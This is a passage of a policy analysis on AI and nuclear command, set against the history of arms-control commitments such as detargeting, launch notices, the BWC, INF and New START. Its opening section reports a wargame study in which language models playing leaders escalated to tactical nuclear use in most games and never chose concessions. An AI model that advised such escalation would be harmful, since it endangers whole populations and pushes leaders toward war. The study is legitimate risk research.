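Language models could add a different kind of risk if they advised leaders during a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

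On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored each option for escalation, giving 450 to a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

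Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, which Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives as 20 out of 21. The figure counts games, not decisions, in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. It may overstate nuclear use, because two of the options above 450 were threats to destroy cities or launch a strategic strike. The models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Both sides also made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, while its text gives both results.

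The effect of deadlines is more relevant to nuclear command than the 95 per cent figure. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. If a military used such a model to rank a leader's options, the model's advice might become more aggressive when time was short and staff had the least opportunity to question it. The tournament had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

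The game's rules encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. With only 21 games, he does not claim statistical confidence in all of his findings. He also expected newer models, which might behave differently, to replace these three soon.

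The simulation also included accidents. A random rule escalated some nuclear-level choices by one to three steps, with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. About 86 per cent of the games had at least one such accident, but that figure reflects the rule and does not measure how often real systems fail. Two of the three all-out wars occurred because the rule had escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2.

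The simulation had no sensors, analysts, authentication codes or launch crews, any of which might stop a mistaken order or introduce a new error in a real command system. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. AI Frontiers replies that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. That may be true of leaders who have formed a judgement, but the monitoring experiments suggest that people with an automated aid may not look for the evidence they would need to form one. The study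 supports the idea that AI advice could push a crisis towards war, but it can't be used to estimate the probability in the formula.

### Whether leaders judge the risk correctly

The accident term gives a leader a reason not to cheat only if the leader believes the risk is real. In the earlier example, an added risk of one in 1,000 removed any reason to cheat. If the leader thinks the risk is one in 10,000, T falls only from 5 to 4.9, and the rival needs a 5 per cent chance of detection in calm times and 45 per cent in a crisis, almost the same as with no accident risk.

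Leaders are most likely to make this mistake with new technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages in the adoption of a technology. People first trust it too much, then trust it too little after accidents and disappointments, and with experience learn what to expect from it. The article describes the first stage as the most dangerous. It also gives a reason for optimism, since armed forces test their systems strictly and want full control over weapons of mass destruction. But they cannot gain much experience of AI in nuclear warning, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from, and they may trust a system too much after it has worked for ten years without an attack.

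A frightened ruler may understand the risk of an accident and still accept it, because he thinks an enemy is more likely to kill him than a computer is to make a mistake. The article names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as vulnerable states that automation might tempt more. If a frightened ruler values a breach at T = 8, the added accident risk would have to reach four in 1,000 each year to cancel the gain, four times the figure in the calm example.

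## How have comparable nuclear commitments fared?

Nuclear-armed states have made promises to each other since the early 1960s, and how well they have kept them has depended on what they promised. Washington and Moscow still warn each other of missile tests, although the rest of their arms control has largely collapsed. The Soviet Union secretly violated a ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, for most of two decades. Two treaties with inspectors worked for years before one side stopped complying or cooperating. Outsiders could not check promises about missile targets or stored warheads, so much of the record on whether states kept them is missing.

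| Commitment | How others could check | What happened | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons | No agreed means | Large cuts, then a dispute over whether Russia had finished | Diplomatic complaints |
| 1994 pledge not to target each other | No agreed means | No known breach | Unknown |
| 1988 agreement to announce long-range missile launches | Satellites and radars see each launch | Still running in 2026 | Untested |
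| Yearly India-Pakistan lists of nuclear facilities | Each side sees whether a list arrives, but not whether it is complete | Exchanges since 1992 | Untested |
| 1972 ban on biological weapons | Intelligence only | Large secret Soviet programme | Very little |
| 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but Russia later built a new one, according to Washington | The United States left and the treaty ended |
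| New START (2010) | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 | The United States withheld its own data |
| 2022 statement that nuclear war must never be fought | Nothing specific to check | Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, but nobody used nuclear weapons | Nothing, as it required no particular conduct |

### Pledges that nobody could check

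The nearest precedent for a promise of human control is one that Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made in January 1994, because it concerned the settings of a machine. In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), they said they would order the "detargeting" of the strategic missiles under their command by 30 May. They presented this as the first time in the nuclear age that the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces day to day on the presumption that they were adversaries.

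Detargeting required only a small technical change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* explains that three of the four American missile types then in service held no target data. The older Minuteman III's computer always needs a reference, so the United States set it to areas of open ocean. Either country could retarget its missiles within seconds or minutes.

*Strategic Detargeting*, in The Moscow Times, reports that outside observers were never able to confirm the new settings. It still argues that the agreement made an accidental nuclear war less likely, since a missile that Russia lost control of would at least not be aimed at the United States. Critics said that nobody could verify the pledge and that it had no military significance, while supporters valued it as a symbol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge*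 (1997). Yeltsin had announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Removing warheads would have required physical work at missile bases, whereas a change of target is invisible from outside.

Nobody has publicly established a breach in more than thirty years, but there was no way to detect one. Each government also knew the other could quickly reverse the change, so neither had much reason to rely on it. A promise that analysts will check the raw data is just as easy to reverse, but a promise not to build an automated launch system is harder to reverse.

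A larger unverified promise, made in 1991, covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields and naval combat. On 27 September George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in US tactical weapons and challenged the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move the weapons on surface ships and multipurpose submarines into central storage. Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat expanded the pledge for Russia in January 1992. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* calls these "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which bound the governments politically but not legally and included no verification.

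The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992 worked quickly, whereas the talks that produced START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, had taken about nine years. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). The initiatives may not account for all of that reduction. The American and Soviet governments each had their own reasons to act. German reunification had removed much of the purpose of American nuclear artillery, and Soviet leaders feared losing control of warheads in republics that were breaking away.

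Whether Russia completed its promised reductions is still in dispute. In the 2000s its foreign ministry said that it had "practically carried out in full" all of them. The U.S. State Department told Arms Control Today that Russia had been implementing them "for the most part". American officials have complained that Russia kept warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. The U.S. State Department (2020) still gave the initiatives their own section in its yearly compliance report, alongside the treaties. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that report for offering little evidence.

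The dispute is hard to settle because the pledges were vague. Gorbachev, for example, said that a "portion" of the warheads for air defence missiles would be destroyed, but gave no number. Outsiders still have to estimate what Russia has, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts the whole inventory at about 5,420 warheads.

In the same statement in the 2000s, the Russian ministry said that all of Russia's tactical weapons were on its own territory, and contrasted this with the American practice of keeping bombs in Europe. In 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had deployed some of its tactical weapons to Belarus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia faced few consequences for any of this beyond the complaints. Washington could have threatened to bring back its own weapons, but for years it had little wish to.

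A government needs time and factories to replace tactical warheads it has dismantled, but it can use a copy to restore software it had promised to delete. A future treaty could also let inspectors count the remaining warheads.

### Notices that rivals can check

The 1988 missile launch agreement has the best record of any of these commitments. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile launch (U.S. State Department, *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*).

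The agreement requires each side to reveal very little about its forces. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the submarine's position stays secret. The side giving notice decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice remains valid for four days, and the side that gave it need not report a cancellation or a delay within that time. The agreement has no inspectors and hardly needs them, because the other side's satellites and radars would detect an unannounced launch within minutes.

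Earlier agreements left gaps in the notice countries had to give of missile launches. A 1971 agreement covered only launches that went beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other party. A 1972 agreement relied on warnings to ships and aircraft, and the country issuing a warning did not have to specify the danger. Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all long-range missile launches in 1982, but the proposal remained part of the START talks until May 1988, when the United States suggested a separate agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it that month.

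The notices travel through round-the-clock nuclear risk reduction centres, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes how the United States also used the centres' link on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that its heightened defensive posture was not aimed at Russia.

The agreement has since survived the worst relations between the two countries in decades. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, its foreign ministry said that it would continue to send the 1988 notices, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Asked the following month about warnings of test launches, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that "there won't be notifications at all", as Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended* reported. But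 a day later he told reporters that Russia would still abide by the 1988 agreement, according to TASS.

In November 2024 Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. TASS reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had no duty to announce the launch, because the missile was not intercontinental, but had sent the United States an automated warning 30 minutes beforehand. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the United States received notice "through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia pre-notified US of Oreshnik missile strike before attack on Dnipro*. Moscow had an obvious reason to send the warning, because American officers watching the launch could not have told from the missile's flight whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

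Russia also notified the United States of its test of the Sarmat intercontinental missile in May 2026, three months after New START expired, Peskov said in Vedomosti's *Песков: Россия уведомила США об испытаниях «Сармата»* (2026). In August its foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for all states to give a day's notice of such launches. The ministry said Russia already gave the United States such notice on a reciprocal basis, according to the state broadcaster RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

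Looser or more ambitious arrangements have done worse. Russia once voluntarily announced its launches to other states, but had stopped by 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust also kept Washington and Moscow from opening a Joint Data Exchange Center or setting up a more intrusive notification system, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026). The study finds that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The Hague Code of Conduct, which asks its members to announce missile and space launches, has 145 members, but China, North Korea and Pakistan are not among them.

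China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has refused one with the United States, which it suspects would help American intelligence and expose its operations. It still notified Washington before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. Before a submarine-launched test on 6 July 2026, it reportedly gave little advance notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China and the United States have no agreed minimum for notice, so there is no way to determine whether this was a breach.

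In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of those facilities every year. They have exchanged lists every 1 January since 1992, including in 2002, when their armies were mobilised along the border. Neither government has the right to check whether the other's list is complete, and each has reportedly suspected the other of leaving something out. The long record of exchanges is therefore good evidence that both governments hand over lists on schedule, but much weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

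India and Pakistan also have an agreement under which they notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of an accidental launch.

A missile launch happens at a particular moment and is visible from space. A military can run AI in a command centre all day without doing anything a rival would see, so the rival would not know that a notice about software was missing. Exchanging descriptions of AI systems would be more like exchanging the Indian and Pakistani lists than giving the 1988 launch notices.

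### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto there.

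The United States had already given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for germs that it could not reliably control. The Soviet government thought such weapons were useful and expanded its programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. Some who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

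In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, and in 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. That is the first year covered by *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a review of 35 years of American findings. But some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and nobody could get into the plant to test it. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear to Western governments only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

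The Soviet Union faced few consequences for the breach. The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's account with Gorbachev in private, because they did not want to weaken him or endanger the other agreements they were negotiating with him. Bush signed START I in Moscow in July 1991. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military sites. A separate effort to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Inspections of nuclear command would face the same trade-off.

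The Soviet biological weapons programme undermines the idea that a clear, nearly universal ban will restrain a state that wants what it forbids. The Soviet military thought biological weapons would be valuable in war, so the case is a less useful guide to the American, British and French governments, which show no sign of wanting a machine that can launch their missiles. The accident at Sverdlovsk also gave outsiders a clue they could investigate, whereas a faulty warning program might produce false alarms for years without anybody outside the command centre hearing of them.

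### Treaties with inspectors

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them in front of each other's inspectors. The right to inspect ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. In 2018 American officials explained how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. They said Russia had used such a launcher to fly the missile well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Either test could pass as legal by itself, but together they gave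 Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The parts of an automated launch system could also look legal to an inspector who saw them separately, since a state may legitimately own both a program that assesses warnings and a computer that transmits orders.

Detection did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States complained about the violations for five years and cited them when it left the treaty in August 2019, as Wired-Gov's *New START Expiry* (2026) notes. Russia lost the treaty's protection against American missiles of the same class, but its leaders had complained since the 2000s that the ban restricted them while China and others built such missiles freely. Ending an agreement does little to punish a state that no longer values it. Russia has since stopped holding back from deploying such missiles, according to GZERO Media's *Russia ends missile deployment ban*.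 The Oreshnik that hit Dnipro was an intermediate-range missile.

New START ended differently, because Russia publicly withdrew its cooperation. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 21 February 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* points out that the treaty has no clause allowing suspension, and Washington called the move "legally invalid". Russia stopped the data exchanges anyway but promised to stay within the numerical limits.

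The United States responded by withholding similar information. From June 2023 it stopped telling Russia where American missiles and launchers were and sharing flight data from its missile tests, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). Neither side abandoned the limits or the 1988 notices. The American response was milder than the permanent end to cooperation that simple models of punishment assume, and it did not change Russia's position.

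From then until it expired, New START was an unverified promise. A commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council says the treaty had been reduced to "good-faith commitments". The Pentagon said repeatedly in the weeks after the suspension that it saw no change in Russia's strategic posture. But the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that without Russian data it could not give figures for Russia's total forces. Satellites could still find silos and submarines, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried, which had been one reason for sending inspectors.

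New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. A senior American official had meanwhile pointed out that the United States could deploy nuclear weapons from its reserve if the president ordered it.

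The treaty's legal force made Russia's breach easier to identify, because the United States could cite the articles Russia was ignoring, but it gave no one a way to make Russia obey them.

### The statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022, the five nuclear powers in the NPT jointly endorsed Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also reaffirmed that they were not targeting one another or any other state with nuclear weapons, which extended the 1994 detargeting pledge to all five.

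Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert, and Russian officials made a series of nuclear threats during the war. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after three meetings under the Biden administration. In 2024 Russia published a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States repeated the sentence at Shenzhen.

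None of this clearly broke the statement, because a government can believe that nobody should fight a nuclear war and still threaten to start one. No state has used a nuclear weapon since, but fear of retaliation would explain that equally well. The sentence agreed in Lima is more specific, so a state could break it. But both texts state a principle and leave each government to decide what it requires.

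### Are the lasting commitments only the cheap ones?

Every missile test lets the other side check whether it was notified beforehand. A pledge not to do something that can be done in secret offers no such checks, so a long quiet period proves little about compliance. As with a clean inspection, the reassurance depends on how likely a breach was to be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a breach. If it would notice 95 per cent of breaches within ten years, a quiet decade lowers its estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would notice only 10 per cent, the estimate falls only to about 18 per cent. Promises about detargeting and human control are clearly closer to the second case.

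The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 review shows the difference. It reports that Russia still stands by its commitment to give notice of missile launches and that China gave little warning of its July test. But it finds it "unclear" whether the United States or China has taken any steps to implement the sentence they agreed on in Lima two years earlier.

Launch notices may also owe their good record more to how little they require of governments than to their design. A government only has to send a message, which prevents no test and reveals little that the other side's radars would not detect the next day. Governments have tended to refuse or abandon measures that required more, such as the joint data centre, the inspections under New START and, in China's case, a notification agreement with Washington. The measures still running in 2026 are those that no government had much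 reason to leave, so their survival does not show that a similar format would hold a state to a promise it found burdensome.

One comparison partly avoids this problem. Between 1988 and 1991, the Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while American inspectors watched. During the same years it was secretly developing biological weapons, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat. It was keeping a demanding missile ban while breaking the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors. Inspection cannot be the whole explanation, because the missile treaty also gave Gorbachev matching American cuts, and the biological programme had powerful backers who told political leaders as little as they could. Still, it is hard to believe that Biopreparat would have grown as large if foreign inspectors had been able to visit its institutes.

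For the United States, Britain and France, a promise not to automate launch resembles detargeting, because they give up little by keeping it and nobody else can confirm that they do. A broad promise about decision support is closer to the biological weapons ban, because armed forces want what it would restrict and could adopt it in secret. Foreign governments took until 1989 to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, even though it needed laboratories, production plants and tens of thousands of workers. Reducing the human checks in a warning centre would be easier to hide because it needs none of these.

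## Do these commitments add anything to national launch procedures?

The commitments add very little to the rules about who may order a nuclear launch, because the nuclear-armed states that publish such rules already reserve the order for a national leader or a small group of leaders. The broader commitments add more to the earlier steps, in which people and software turn sensor data into a warning, because published launch rules rarely cover them. But there is no public evidence that any government has changed a nuclear programme because of a promise about human control.

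### The American procedure

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons. He can consult advisers, but according to the Congressional Research Service he does not need their agreement or Congress's, and neither can overrule him. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, wrote in War on the Rocks (*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*) that AI can help design warheads but decisions on using them are "reserved for the President alone".

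The president gives the order to officers in a military command centre, after reading out a code from a card to identify himself. They send an encrypted message to the launch crews, who compare its codes with codes from a locked safe. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and a second crew elsewhere must normally do the same before the missiles will launch. Submarine crews also divide the job among several people. The Defense Department applies a similar two-person rule to storage and maintenance, so that nobody is alone with a nuclear weapon and each person can recognise a mistake or unauthorised act by the other.

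These checks establish that an order is genuine, but they do not test the warning that led to it, since crews do not see the sensor data. Officers can refuse an illegal order, as General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would. But they have no right to reject a lawful order because they doubt the warning.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop covered warnings of an attack, because it extended to "informing" the president's decisions. In October 2024 the Biden White House turned that promise into an instruction when its framework for national security agencies prohibited using AI to remove that human.

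Congress added its own provision that December, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the positive human actions needed to execute a president's decision. It therefore covers how an order is transmitted and executed, which the sentence agreed in Lima does not mention. It does not require a human in the steps that inform the decision, and the same section supports using AI to strengthen early-warning networks. It is also weak law, because it is a statement of policy with no penalty or duty to report.

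American policy was changing again by late 2026. In March the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review because the 2018 one was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That review predates the human-in-the-loop promise. The Pentagon has since begun a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports Colby as saying that officials were also re-examining the guidance on nuclear employment, including the responsibilities of the head of Strategic Command and the defence secretary's authorities. The people who advise the president and carry out his orders could therefore get new instructions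 even if his own authority does not change.

Congress was meanwhile considering an outright ban. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. According to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a July attempt to open debate in the full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46, with 60 needed to pass. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in mid-November, and floor votes were unlikely before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

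### Procedures in the other nuclear-armed states

Russia's published policy on nuclear deterrence, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. His order would pass through the General Staff. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have their own communication briefcases, but outside analysts do not know whether the president needs either man's cooperation. The policy lists "reliable" information about an incoming missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use, but does not specify who must judge that information reliable, or how.

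According to China's defence white papers, the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, directly commands the country's nuclear missile force. The papers describe the force raising its readiness and striking back on the commission's orders. China publishes almost nothing about how crews authenticate those orders.

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and more than one person must act to authenticate and carry out the order. Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters do part of the job of a dead hand without a machine, since the prime minister decides in advance and the commanders carry out the decision. In France the president alone gives the order, and the defence code makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for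 having it carried out.

India's rules, published in January 2003, require authorisation from the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs. The government said at the time that it had also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but did not describe them. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which has its legal basis in a 2010 act, brings together ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 added a commander of a National Strategic Command, who is drawn from the army. Pakistani officials have described rules requiring two or three people to act together, but outsiders cannot check these rules.

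Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it has no official launch procedure. Historians generally believe the prime minister would decide, perhaps together with the defence minister. North Korea's law reserves the decision for Kim Jong Un, except in its clause on automatic retaliation.

### What each commitment adds

| State | Who orders a launch | Commitment on human control | What the commitment adds to published rules |
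|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | 2022 joint paper, Seoul Blueprint, Lima sentence | An international audience for an existing policy |
| Russia | President | No shared text | Nothing |
| China | Central Military Commission | Lima sentence | A promise to a rival, covering only the decision |
| Britain | Prime minister | 2022 joint paper, Seoul Blueprint | Human involvement in informing and executing the decision |
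| France | President | 2022 joint paper, Seoul Blueprint | The same as for Britain |
| India | Political Council | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | A public assurance, with no further steps covered |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority | Seoul Blueprint | On paper, the same as for Britain |
| Israel | Not officially known | None | Nothing |

A commitment can go further than a national rule, as Britain's case shows. Its defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. A prime minister could keep that promise while relying entirely on a machine's account of an attack. The joint paper that Britain issued with France and the United States later that summer also covers the actions critical to informing the prime minister's decision. This broader commitment may have been new only to the public, since the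 three countries described it as long-standing policy.

The value of the Lima sentence depends partly on what "the decision" means. American doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, divides nuclear command into five functions, one of which, decision-making, includes assessment, review and consultation. An American official could therefore argue that human control over the decision must include control over assessing a warning. But the Lima text does not define "decision", and there is no sign that China has accepted the American definition.

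In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia endorsed human control over weapons that use AI but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Such terms would let others test Russia's conduct.

### The case that the commitments ask for little

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually keep their treaties. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, feel some obligation to obey them, and save effort by following a settled rule instead of recalculating its benefits every day. When states do break a rule, the cause is often unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to change domestic practice. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended asking governments to explain their conduct and helping them to comply, while relying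 much less on punishment.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally high, but argued that this was often because states wrote treaties that required little more than they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more reason to cheat on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. So a good record under shallow agreements does not show that states would keep a demanding one without the threat of punishment.

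Suppose a government promises to keep at least four analysts on each shift in a warning centre. If it would have kept six anyway, the promise has no depth. If it would have cut the number to two, the promise keeps two more analysts on each shift. An outsider would find full compliance in both cases. To measure depth, she would need to know how many analysts the government would have kept without the promise.

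The American evidence suggests that a commitment to human control over the launch decision adds almost nothing to national procedures. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to the paraphrase in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*. He called human control over the decision "a good place to start". A year earlier, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* had pointed out that the United States would give up nothing in such a deal because it had already made the commitment on its own. The article suggested that this might even have made the American offer less attractive to China.

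A binding ban might not change much either. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, among other uses. Newswav reported that the Pentagon insisted it already complied with the bill's limits. If that is true, the bill would turn current practice into law without stopping any existing programme.

Supporters of international commitments accept part of this criticism. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) assumes that states still have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

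The argument is less convincing for the steps that inform a decision, where armed forces want faster software. A promise to keep people involved in those steps could be substantive, and some governments evidently thought it might restrict them or at least needed more discussion. The American official Bonnie Jenkins told the UN in November 2023 that Washington had removed the nuclear clause from its Political Declaration so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for other states. But the three Western governments can avoid most of the burden of their own promise by classing an inconvenient check as not "critical".

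### What a shallow promise could still do

An agreement can come to restrict states more without any change to its text. If neither the United States nor China wants automated launch today, a promise not to adopt it doesn't change what they do now, but it will restrict them if better software or a more vulnerable arsenal makes automation attractive in ten years. Such a promise is also easier to agree on before a military command has built its plans around the technology and contractors depend on the work.

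The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a partial precedent. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower had much use for them there. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and that placing it in orbit would violate the treaty. Putin denied having any such plan. The treaty gave Washington a clear standard to cite, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it has held Russia back. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect trouble, because an agreement made when nobody wanted to cheat may have no penalty ready for later violations.

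A promise may also survive a change of government. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, yet in May 2026 his administration repeated the human-in-the-loop promise in its report to the NPT review conference. Two months earlier, Colby had told senators that the 2018 posture review was sufficient, passing over the domestic source of that policy. The conference thus gave the administration an occasion to restate it. This is the best evidence that the commitments help a policy to last, but there is another explanation. Every president has a personal interest in keeping the launch decision, so Trump might have held to the policy even if Biden had promised nothing abroad. It is also unclear how far the detailed rules have survived. Trump signed his own memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026, and Liang's account of it does not settle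 whether the prohibition in Biden's 2024 framework still applies.

Officials who consider a change dangerous could cite a promise to oppose it. Suppose a planner proposes a display that shows analysts the software's estimate of an attack but hides the raw data. A British officer could object that this breaks the government's promise to keep humans involved in informing the decision. A Chinese officer could not base the same objection on the Lima sentence, which is narrower. An American officer could cite national policy without mentioning any foreign commitment.

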